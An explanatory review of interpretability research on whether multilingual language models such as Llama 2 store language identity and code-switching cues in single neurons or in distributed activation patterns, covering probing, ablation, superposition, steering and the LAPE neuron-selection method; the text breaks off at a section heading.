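# Are Language Identity and Code-Switching Cues in Multilingual Language Models Carried by Single Neurons or by Distributed Activation Patterns?

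## Language models, their neurons, and what code-switching is

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most large models learn from many languages at once, in very unequal amounts. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta with public weights, was trained on about two trillion tokens, of which 89.7% were English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024, *Do Llamas Work in English?*). The Chinese share still comes to 2.6 billion tokens, and Llama 2 can write Chinese.

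Multilingual language models are not designed with separate parts for French or Hindi. They learn information about language during training, and researchers disagree about how the models store it among their billions of parameters. Some think a small set of neurons carries it, so finding those neurons would let someone identify or change the language in use. Others think it consists of patterns across many units, none of which matters much alone. Text that mixes languages makes the question harder because the model has to handle two languages in one sentence.

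### One token's path through a Llama model

Wendler's team gave Llama 2 prompts that list four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"). The prompt ends with the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark, and the correct continuation is 花. The model computes its prediction from the last token, the quotation mark, which on its own has nothing to do with flowers or Chinese.

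First the model looks the token up in a table that holds one fixed vector for each of its 32,000 vocabulary entries. This vector is the starting point of the token's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2. The list keeps that length to the end. Each layer computes a correction and adds it:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *j*, and $f_j$ is what that layer computes from token *i* and the tokens before it. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so whatever an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

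A layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only place where information passes between tokens. The model compares the current token's hidden state with those of the earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current one. In this example, attention adds to the quotation mark's hidden state the information that the word in question is *fleur* and that the answer should be Chinese.

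The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. In Llama models it has a gated form:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{gate}) \otimes xW_{up}\big)\,W_{down}$$

The input *x* is the hidden state after attention, rescaled to a standard size. Two matrices, $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, each turn it into a longer list of about 11,000 numbers. The function SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, multiplies *z* by a number between 0 and 1, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The sign ⊗ means multiplication entry by entry, so the first list, after SiLU, scales each entry of the second. Finally, $W_{down}$ turns the product back into 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Shazeer proposed this design, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2,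 Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it, so the same structure is found in many models besides Llama 2.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into a score for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

### What a neuron is, and what it is not

*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as one column of the first feed-forward matrix ($W_{gate}$ above) together with the non-linear function that follows it. The activation value of neuron *j* is the *j*-th entry of $\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{gate})$, which depends on how well the input $x$ matches the pattern in column *j*. The neuron counts as active when this value is above zero. The layer multiplies the value by the *j*-th entry of $xW_{up}$, scales the pattern in row *j* of $W_{down}$ by the product, and adds the result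 to the hidden state.

By convention, a neuron counts as "active" whenever its activation is above zero, even if it contributes almost nothing. This can happen when the activation is barely above zero or when the other factor in the product is tiny. A neuron that fires often on French text may therefore contribute little to how the model processes French.

A coordinate is one of the 4,096 entries of the hidden state. Each neuron belongs to a single layer, but the same coordinates run through every layer, and any neuron in any layer can add to them. A neuron's row in $W_{down}$ has an entry for every coordinate, so a language signal spread across thousands of coordinates could still come from a handful of neurons. A result about coordinates therefore doesn't establish whether few or many neurons carry the signal.

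The table takes layers and coordinates from Wendler's team and total neurons from Tang's; the last column is simple division.

| Model | Layers | Coordinates | Neurons, all layers | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 4,096 | about 352,000 | about 11,000 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 5,120 | about 553,000 | about 14,000 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 8,192 | about 2.29 million | about 29,000 |

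Even one percent of the neurons in the largest model is nearly 23,000 neurons. Percentages also depend on how a neuron is defined. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, count any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention matrices, so their percentages and Tang's have different denominators.

### The language being read and the language to be written

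"Language identity" can mean the language of the input or the language the output should be in. In an ordinary conversation these are the same, so they are easy to confuse. A unit that responds to French input and a unit that promotes French output will both be active on a French page. The *fleur* prompt separates the two because the word is French and the answer has to be Chinese.

A single token is often not enough to identify the language of a text or to tell whether the text has switched languages. The token "an" is common in English, French and German, as Wendler and colleagues point out, so the model has to use context.

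Both kinds of language identity also differ from meaning. In 2025 Dumas and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. As *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) summarizes the evidence, models encode the language and the concept separately, experimenters can change one without the other, and the language becomes fixed earlier in the network.

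### Code-switching and its grammatical frame

Code-switching means alternating between languages within a text or a sentence. Bilingual people often do it to mark closeness, to quote someone, or because a technical word comes to mind more easily in one language. *Code Mixologist* (2026) notes that, in stricter usage, code-switching happens between sentences and code-mixing happens within a clause, but that many writers use the terms interchangeably.

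Gupta, Bhogal and Ghosh (2024), in *Multilingual Controlled Generation And Gold-Standard-Agnostic Evaluation of Code-Mixed Sentences*, give an English-Hindi example that means "Select the line to invert":

| Line | को (*ko*) | invert | करने (*karne*) | के लिए (*ke liye*) | select | करें (*karen*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | object marker | invert | doing | for | select | do (polite request) |
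| English | Hindi | English | Hindi | Hindi | English | Hindi |

The three content words are English. The rest is Hindi: the marker after the object, the "for" that follows its phrase, the main verb at the end, and two forms of "do" that carry the verb endings. Speakers add "do" because Hindi verbs show gender and other information in their endings. Replacing *khelta* with *plays* in *vaha khelta hai* ("he plays") gives *vaha plays hai*, which is ungrammatical. Speakers usually say *vaha play karta hai* instead, roughly "he play does".

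Hindi is the matrix language of this sentence, meaning that it provides the grammatical frame, and English is the embedded language. This distinction comes from Carol Myers-Scotton's Matrix Language Frame theory, which makes testable predictions. For Welsh and English, *Switchmate! An Electrophysiological Attempt to Adjudicate Between Competing Accounts of Adjective-Noun Code-Switching* gives the prediction that if the finite verb is Welsh, the adjective should follow its noun, whichever language the adjective comes from.

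Real sentences do not always fit one language's frame clearly, so giving a mixed sentence a single language label involves a choice. Iakovenko and Hain (2024), in *Methods for Automatic Matrix Language Determination of Code-Switched Speech*, turned the theory into three automatic rules and ran them on transcripts of English-Mandarin speech from Singapore. One rule uses the language surrounding single inserted words, another uses word order, and the third uses function words such as determiners and conjunctions. The first and third mostly agreed where both applied (a correlation of 0.83), but word order agreed only weakly with either (0.36 and 0.31). Part of that gap surely comes from the small language models behind the word-order rule, which could pick the original order of a sentence out of its shuffled versions only 37% of the time. Still, "but 我的parents 都没有sponsor 我" ("but my parents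 haven't sponsored me") has a Mandarin frame by two rules and an English one by the function-word rule, presumably because of *but*.

### What gives a switch away

Script is the easiest cue. Devanagari and Latin letters have separate character codes, so a change of script clearly marks a switch between languages such as Hindi and English. Script doesn't help with Spanish and English, which both use Latin letters, and it often doesn't help with Hindi and English either, because people online commonly type Hindi in Latin letters.

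The cues are then word forms, function words and word order. *Shallow Parsing Pipeline for Hindi-English Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) quotes a post that begins "To tum divya bharti mandir marriage kendra ko donate karna", in which someone tells a friend to donate to a marriage centre. The first word is Hindi for "so", but it is spelled like English *to*. Only the surrounding words show that it is Hindi: *tum* ("you") comes straight after it, *ko* and *karna* ("to do") come near the end, and the verb is last.

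Their program for labelling each word as Hindi, English or other shows how much context can matter. With word frequencies from a British corpus, it was 61.3% accurate. Adding lists of English spelling variants and Hindi words raised accuracy to 77.5%, adding short runs of words raised it to 93.2%, and adding prefixes and suffixes raised it to 94.0%. A method that labelled the whole sequence together also beat one that classified words separately. Sharma's team took this as a sign that the frame gives mixed text a structure of its own. A language model also has to tell the languages apart, so a unit that only detects Devanagari, or the word *the*, could be mistaken for one that represents Hindi or English.

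### Switches nobody asked for

Models also switch languages without being asked to. In an example from *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025), a model working on an English question about divisibility switches to Chinese for a few lines of reasoning, then returns to English. The researchers found such mixing most often when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. It occurred mostly in the reasoning, while the final answers tended to stay in the user's language.

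In writing, this can resemble a bilingual's code-switching, and Wang's team describe it as similar behaviour. But a bilingual speaker usually switches with an audience who shares both languages, whereas the model has failed to keep to the output language, or at least departed from what the user expected. Mixed input tests how a model tracks the language it reads, while an unrequested switch tests how it settles on the language it writes. Neither problem had been solved by October 2025, when Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, reviewed 327 studies and concluded that most language models still struggled with mixed-language input.

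### Three stages of depth, and what has happened to them

Most researchers divide the layers of a multilingual model into three stages. Early layers map words from different languages towards shared meaning, middle layers process that meaning in a space that is often biased towards English, and late layers turn the result into words of the target language. This version of the account comes from Wendler's 2024 study of Llama 2.

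The study uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, the first 40 layers gave almost uniform probabilities over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, the probability was concentrated on fewer tokens, and the English word was the most likely. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers.

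Wendler's team propose that Llama 2's middle layers hold concepts, which sit closer to English words because English dominated training, and that the same vectors also carry information about the target language. By their measure, the hidden state in these layers lay mostly outside the directions that correspond to output words, so the logit lens could not detect most of it. They stop short of concluding that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. Zhao and colleagues made the stronger claim that the model reasons in English and converts back at the end.

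Recent papers still use both versions. *LinguaMap* (2026) describes English as the internal default, while *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a shared concept space. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) uses the three stages as a working guide to divide a 24-layer model into layers 0–9, 10–15 and 16–23.

The lean toward English now looks less general than it did. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) found it strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, the latter two having had broader multilingual training. The result also depended on the method used. On the same hidden states, the logit lens gave much more weight to English than a method that compares each hidden state with the typical activations of each language. The gap was especially clear in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In OLMo-2, languages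 stayed separate through nearly all the layers, with no distinct mixing phase near the start. Neither method can be checked against a ground truth, and the models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but a claim that a model "works in English" now needs to specify how that was measured.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, split the last stage of the three-stage account in two. They did so because the number of neurons active in all ten languages they tested peaked in the last layer, where the three-stage account predicts language-specific neurons. They studied two models tuned for mathematics, so the pattern may not hold for all models. They also describe many neurons that are active in several languages but not all.

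The most direct challenge concerns the middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly report language-specific features in the first and last layers, but its full title gives the answer "Everywhere". *LangFIR* (2026) cites work by Gurgurov and colleagues that places language-specific structure mainly in later layers. The two are compatible if the signal is present throughout but strongest in later layers. That would rule out middle layers with no trace of language, but Wendler's version does not require such layers.

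### Four questions

When someone says that language "is in" certain neurons, or that it is "spread out", they may be answering any of four questions:

1. How many units carry the information? It is localised if reading or removing a few of them accounts for most of the effect, and distributed if many units each contribute a little and no small set will do.
2. In which layers do those units lie? A signal can be compact within one layer and still recur in all 80.
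3. Do the units serve one language only, or do related languages share them, as the neurons in Zhang's study suggest?
4. Does the model need them? Language may be easy to read from a unit that the rest of the network hardly uses, so a unit can be informative without being necessary.

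## How to test whether information is concentrated or spread out

Suppose we record 100 units of a model, such as neurons, while it reads French and German texts. Each unit gives one number per text. Within each language, a unit's numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the units vary independently. The only clue to the language is that a unit's average can differ between French and German.

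In code A, one unit's average differs by 3 between the two languages, and the other 99 units have the same average in both. In code B, the average of each of the 100 units differs by 0.3 between the languages.

With one unit, the best way to guess the language is to put a threshold halfway between the two averages. If the averages lie *d* standard deviations apart and both languages are equally common, the guess is right with probability

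$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d/2)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For code A that gives Φ(1.5), about 93%. A single unit of code B gives Φ(0.15), about 56%, hardly better than a coin toss. But a reader of code B can add up all 100 units. The averages of the sum differ by 30, while the noise partly cancels and grows only to √100 = 10. The sum therefore separates the languages by 3 standard deviations, and the reader again scores 93%. In general, independent units combine as $D = \sqrt{d_1^2 + \dots + d_n^2}$.

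A test that reads all the units at once can't tell the two codes apart. They differ when some units are missing:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 units | 93% | 93% |
| Best unit alone | 93% | 56% |
| Best 10 units alone | 93% | 68% |
| Best unit removed | 50% | 93% |
| Best 50 units removed | 50% | 86% |

### Three measurements, and where they disagree

One test measures how a probe's accuracy changes with the number of units it uses. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers train it on the best unit, then on the best two, and so on. Accuracy for code A reaches 93% with one unit and stays there, while accuracy for code B rises slowly as units are added.

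Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, drew such curves for grammatical properties like tense and number in 36 languages. They studied the 768 hidden-state coordinates, which they called neurons, of multilingual BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Choosing 50 coordinates one at a time would have meant training about 38,400 separate probes, which was impractical, so they fitted one 768-dimensional bell curve for each value of a property. Deleting the rows and columns for the other coordinates from that fit gives the probe for any smaller set. On average, 35 coordinates held a reasonable amount of the information, and adding more helped little. Two coordinates were enough to mostly separate the English past tense from the present.

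The Latin results show why such a curve needs a baseline. The probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have scored 65%.

The curve also depends on the probe. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) paired two probes with three ways of ranking coordinates, and also tested each ranking in reverse. In some cases, one probe did better with the worst coordinates first than the other did with its best coordinates first. One of the probes tended to memorise which label went with each word, and this raised its accuracy without improving its ranking.

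Ablation gives a second curve, which plots damage against the number of units removed. In code A, removing the first unit destroys all the information, while in code B, removing half the units lowers accuracy only to 86%.

The effect of removing units depends on how they are removed. Suppose that each unit in code B averages 5 instead of 0, so the reader compares the sum with a threshold of 500. Setting ten units to zero lowers the sum by about 50, which is more than the gap of 30 between the languages. Nearly every text then falls on the same side of the threshold, so accuracy drops to 50%. Setting the same ten units to their average of 5 leaves accuracy at 92%. A researcher who only tried zeroing would wrongly conclude that those ten units were essential.

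The participation ratio summarises the spread in one number. If $v_i$ is the separation that unit *i* contributes,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

For code A this is 81/81 = 1, and for code B it is 81/0.81 = 100. It works as a count of the units that the information is spread across.

These measurements can disagree. Suppose that in a mixed code, one unit separates the languages by 2.4 and the other 99 units each contribute about 0.18, so that the total is still 3. The participation ratio is only 2.4 and the best unit alone scores 88%, which suggest that the code is localised, but the other 99 units together still score 82%.

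The probe and ablation curves conflict more sharply when units are exact copies. If ten units all repeat code A's good unit, noise included, any one of them gives 93%, and removing nine of them also leaves 93%. The probe curve therefore makes the code look localised, while the ablation curve makes it look distributed. The code is redundant, and a study needs both curves to detect that.

### The answer depends on the axes

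In code B, the difference between the French and German averages is the vector (0.3, 0.3, …, 0.3), which has length 3. If we draw a new axis along that vector, a text's position on it is the sum of the 100 unit values divided by 10, and the languages lie 3 standard deviations apart. If we then add 99 more axes at right angles to it, the languages have the same average on each of them. These 100 new axes give code A, which describes the same data points as code B.

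Information about language can lie along a single direction and still involve every unit. In code B, one direction holds all the information about the language, and each of the 100 units supplies a hundredth of it. A paper that reports "a French direction" and a paper that reports French spread over thousands of units may therefore both be right.

Asking whether a few neurons carry language makes sense only if some sets of axes are better than others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why neurons are a natural choice. A feed-forward layer applies its non-linear function (SiLU in Llama models) to each neuron's value separately. Rotating the values first would change the result, so the network treats the neuron axes differently from other axes. They call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes properties more likely to line up with individual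 neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

There is less reason to treat individual hidden-state coordinates as meaningful units. Each layer reads the hidden state through one matrix and writes to it through another, so in principle one can rotate the hidden state, build the opposite rotation into the matrices, and get the same model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a 200-million-parameter model, and its loss barely changed. If the axes are arbitrary, a property should spread over all *d* coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each, or 1/64 in the smallest Llama 2, where *d* = 4096.

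Real models don't quite behave this way. In the same experiments, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values, and a random rotation removed the pattern. The researchers ruled out normalisation and numerical precision as causes. They tentatively attribute the pattern to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each weight. Models trained with random rotations built in learned just as well, so the special coordinates seem to be an unnecessary side effect of training.

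*From Stories to Features* (2026) reports participation ratios for the hidden-state directions of 1,036 concepts, with one direction per concept. In the middle layers, the median was in the hundreds for every model family tested, so a concept's direction typically drew on many coordinates. By comparison, a random direction in 4,096 coordinates has a participation ratio of about 1,365, one third of the total.

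### Superposition

A model may also need to represent more properties than it has units. An *n*-dimensional space can hold only *n* directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Superposition means storing properties along these almost perpendicular directions. This causes interference, meaning that when one property is present, others appear to be slightly present too.

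Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When all five were often present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare properties can share dimensions with little interference because they seldom occur at the same time.

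If the same holds in large models, a language that made up a tiny part of the training text would be more likely than English to share its units with other properties. This is speculation, since Elhage's team say it is very unclear how far their toy results generalise.

Superposition means representing more properties than there are units, which is different from spreading one property across many units. Code B involves every unit, but its 99 unused directions could hold 99 other properties without interference. Each unit would then respond to 100 unrelated properties without any superposition. A neuron that fires for both French and cooking recipes is therefore evidence that properties don't line up with neurons, but it doesn't prove that the model represents more properties than it has neurons.

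Neurons that seem to combine two concepts may often just be responding to a shared spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neuron activity for pairs of sentences that shared a word but not a meaning, such as river *bank* and savings *bank*, with pairs that shared a meaning but not a word. Across nine models, activity overlapped more when the sentences shared a word. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs with a shared word and 0.076 for pairs with a shared meaning. Neurons that seem to respond to a language could also be responding to spelling.

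### What happens after a removal

Removing one unit from the invented codes leaves the others unchanged, but removing one from a real model changes what later layers do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this in models recalling facts. When the experimenters disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect and made up for part of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. They measured how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct next token, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

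They found such self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. On some tokens, removing a head improved the prediction. Normalisation may have accounted for 30% of the repair. Removing a head's output often shortens the hidden-state vector, and rescaling the vector to a standard size then magnifies what remains. They doubted that the rest of the repair had a single explanation.

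Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one. They gave four models statements to judge true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron in layer 18 carried 53% of the verdict, as they measured it by giving the neuron the value it takes on the opposite statement. They then changed the neuron's signal in steps and recorded how much each later unit *r* contributed:

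$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron carries no true-or-false signal, and −1 when it carries the opposite signal. Most of the contributions followed straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on after damage would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later units across the four models, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. These 52 units, which Ahmad's team call counterweights, already opposed the verdict in the intact model, so weakening the original signal also weakened their opposition.

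The lines are straight only for signals within the normal range, and the team chose later units tied to words for truth and falsehood. Within those limits, the experiment is better evidence than a single ablation, which gives only one point on the line. Setting a neuron to zero, replacing its value with its average, or replacing it with its value from another text may each produce a different λ, and most papers don't check which one their method produces.

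This makes a small drop in performance after removing language neurons hard to interpret. Many other neurons may also carry information about French, or the removed neurons may have mattered a great deal and later layers offset the loss.

### Readable information that the model does not use

Antverg and Belinkov found a large gap between the information a probe can extract and the information the model uses. They could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 of multilingual BERT without changing its output. The ranking of coordinates that worked best for small probes was generally worse at finding coordinates that changed the model's words when altered.

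Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, report a similar gap in newer models. They tested 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B. The neurons most specific to a concept such as Paris gave poor control over it. Holding one at a fixed value damaged the text without introducing Paris, but adding a direction that involved many units shifted a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower.

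Identifying a text's language and processing that language well are different abilities, so a test of one can miss damage to the other. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed small sets of weights that mattered most for English, Chinese or French. The three languages still formed separate clusters in the model's final layer, so a probe for language identity would probably have detected little damage. But the damaged models were worse at predicting the brain activity of people listening to a story in the affected language.

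### Why a successful edit does not show where information is stored

A strong enough push on a few units can override the rest, so changing a model's behaviour this way does not prove that those units are where the information is held, though many studies treat it as proof. In Code B, for example, pushing ten of the 100 units towards German by eight times each unit's normal French–German difference moves the sum by 10 × 8 × 0.3 = 24. French texts normally lie 15 below the threshold on average, so they now lie 9 above it, and the reader labels 82% of them as German, even though the ten units hold only a tenth of the signal.

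Antverg and Belinkov got a similar result when they pushed 50 coordinates from the average for one Spanish gender towards the average for the other, by up to eight times the difference between the two. The model made errors on 49% of words, and in 37% of cases it produced the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing 50 coordinates from the same ranking caused errors on only 1% of words.

In the best-known study of the problem, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete. To locate each fact, they scrambled the words naming its subject, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success,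 and adding the fact's location raised that to 94.8%. Edits worked at nearly every layer they tried, including layers where the fact did not seem to be located.

Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the others have added. They don't conclude that the search was wrong. It shows where the information travels, while the edit shows where one can interfere with it.

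Two recent papers extend the point to changing activations while a model runs. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematics answers in which a model writes a plus sign instead of a minus, or the reverse. In all five models they tested causally, the choice of sign became clear mostly in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting one direction from the hidden state reversed 13 of 14 such errors in one set of calculus problems with Llama-3.3-70B, but almost none in Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 encoded the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, and by a much larger margin. The signal's location was as clear in Phi-4 as in the other models, so location alone could not have predicted the failure.

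*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) suggests trying a weak version of an intervention first. The result was a much better predictor of whether the full intervention would work than the memory's apparent location, which added little to predictions.

### Controls for a sound study

A result about language neurons is only as good as its comparisons. The following controls address the errors described above.

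- Compare the chosen units with random units, in the same number and from the same layers. Random units do more than one might expect. When Ait Hou and Hwa trained probes to tell two meanings of a word apart in GPT-2, random neurons scored 69%, so the 91% from their chosen neurons needs comparing with 69% and not with 50%. For language neurons, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) matches the number of neurons whenever it compares selection methods.

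- Match the size of the change as well. Zeroing a neuron that is usually very active moves the hidden state further than zeroing a quiet one, so a fair comparison shifts random neurons by the same amount, or, for directions, adds a random direction of the same length. Wu and colleagues found that a standard recipe for adding directions displaced the hidden state by anything from 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. That difference helped create a false impression that larger models were easier to steer.

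- Choose the units on one set of texts and measure them on another. Suppose a study has 50 texts per language and a model with 352,000 neurons, none of which carries any information about language. By luck alone, the best neuron will seem to separate the languages by about 0.9 standard deviations, three times the true value for a unit in code B. In one of Wu's models, the separation for concept neurons fell from about 6 to about 2 on new data.

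- Make some of the new texts come from a different domain. If the French texts are encyclopedia articles and the German ones are film subtitles, a neuron that detects subtitles will look like a German neuron. Translations of the same sentences help, because they keep the topic and style nearly constant.

- Hold script and vocabulary fixed where possible. Hindi typed in Latin letters can show whether a "Hindi neuron" responds to more than Devanagari. Words and names that two languages spell the same way can show whether a neuron follows the surrounding language or just the spelling.

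- Measure the damage to other languages and to the model as a whole. When Cui and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of the weights that mattered across languages in Qwen2.5-7B, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. French would have suffered badly in that model, but so would everything else.

- Repeat the result with another way of ranking units. In Wu's study, removing the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's predictions gave clear damage specific to Chinese in all 17 models, and damage specific to English in only five. When the team instead ranked neurons by how differently they fired for the two languages, English passed in seven of nine models, as did Chinese.

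## Counting the neurons that respond to one language

The most direct way to look for language neurons is to run text in several languages through a model and record which neurons respond to which language. Because this involves no change to the model, it can show that a neuron's activity correlates with French text, but not that the neuron is necessary for processing French.

### Early finds in small models

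Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched Pythia, a family of openly available models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took European Parliament proceedings in several languages, averaged each neuron's activation over each passage, and trained probes on one neuron at a time. They found one neuron that was active on French text and hardly anywhere else. They called it a context neuron because it responds to the kind of text a token appears in, whatever the token is. To establish this, they checked its activation token by token, since a neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a high average on French passages.

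Zeroing this one neuron in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on French by 8%. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, zeroing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The French neuron also fired on French names in text that was not French. Gurnee and colleagues see such exceptions as compatible with the neuron's main role, but in these cases it is responding to a cue for French rather than to the language of the text.

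Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, repeated the one-neuron probes for German at many points during the 70-million-parameter model's training. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it finds (1 is perfect). In total, 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's neurons, distinguished German from English with an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training. Most lost this ability soon after gaining it, and removing them mostly had no noticeable effect on predictions in either language.

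The exception was neuron 669 in layer 3, with an F1 of 0.97. Fixing it at its average value on English text raised the loss on German by more than 10%. The neuron directly raised the probability of common German tokens and enabled later neurons that complete common German three-token sequences. Both studies used small models, but the German case shows that many more neurons can detect a language than substantially affect the model's loss on it.

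### How LAPE selects neurons

Most later counts use language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and recorded how often each neuron was active. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language *k* on which a neuron's activation is above zero, its LAPE is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

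The left-hand formula scales the neuron's rates so that they add up to 1. The right-hand formula gives the entropy of the scaled rates. The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron is equally active in all of them.

The selection then works as follows:

1. Discard neurons that are seldom active. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all the firing rates, across every neuron and language. In Llama-2-70B it is 0.515, so a neuron must be active on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language.
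2. From the rest, keep the neurons with the lowest LAPE, up to 1% of all the neurons in the model.
3. Assign each of these neurons to every language in which its rate is above the threshold. One neuron can therefore belong to several languages.

Here are four invented neurons and three languages:

| Neuron | French | German | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
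| Indifferent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Selective but rare | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| Always on | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The selective neuron's rates add up to 0.66. Dividing each rate by this total gives 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045, so the entropy is 0.087 + 0.141 + 0.141 = 0.37. The rare neuron has the same proportions and so the same entropy, but the threshold removes it. A neuron that responded only to certain French verb endings might have rates like these. The threshold therefore tends to keep neurons that stay active through most of a text, like the context neurons in Pythia.

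LAPE misses differences in how strongly a neuron activates. Suppose the always-on neuron's average activation is 2.0 on French and 0.2 on both German and Chinese. It carries plenty of information about the language, but because its activation is always above zero, it gets the same score as the indifferent neuron. If we use average activations in the formula instead of firing rates, its entropy falls to 0.57. Tang and colleagues also tried this variant, but preferred firing rates because switching off the neurons this variant selected also harmed other languages. Later methods compare the whole distribution of a neuron's activations.

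### Ranking neurons by how well they predict the language

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a classifier. They used 500 texts in each of six languages. To find French neurons, they averaged each neuron's output over each text and ranked all 3,000 texts by that average. They then scored the neuron by average precision, which is the share of texts that are French from the top of the list down to each French text, averaged over all the French texts. A neuron scores 1 if every French text is at the top of the list and about 0.09, the lowest possible score, if every French text is at the bottom. A random order scores about 0.17.

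They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and also the 1,000 lowest, since a neuron with low activation on French identifies French just as well. LAPE misses such neurons. With seven languages, a neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in six of them and 3% in the seventh has a LAPE of 1.82, close to the maximum of 1.95. Average precision also detects neurons that are always active but at a strength that varies by language, because it uses activation strength.

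The two methods count different units, however. Kojima and colleagues list 1,359,872 neurons for Llama-2-7B, while LAPE studies count about 352,000. The larger figure comes to 42,496 per layer, which equals the number of outputs from all seven weight matrices in a layer, including the attention matrices. Many of the "neurons" Kojima and colleagues count are therefore not feed-forward neurons.

### The counts in Llama 2 and BLOOM

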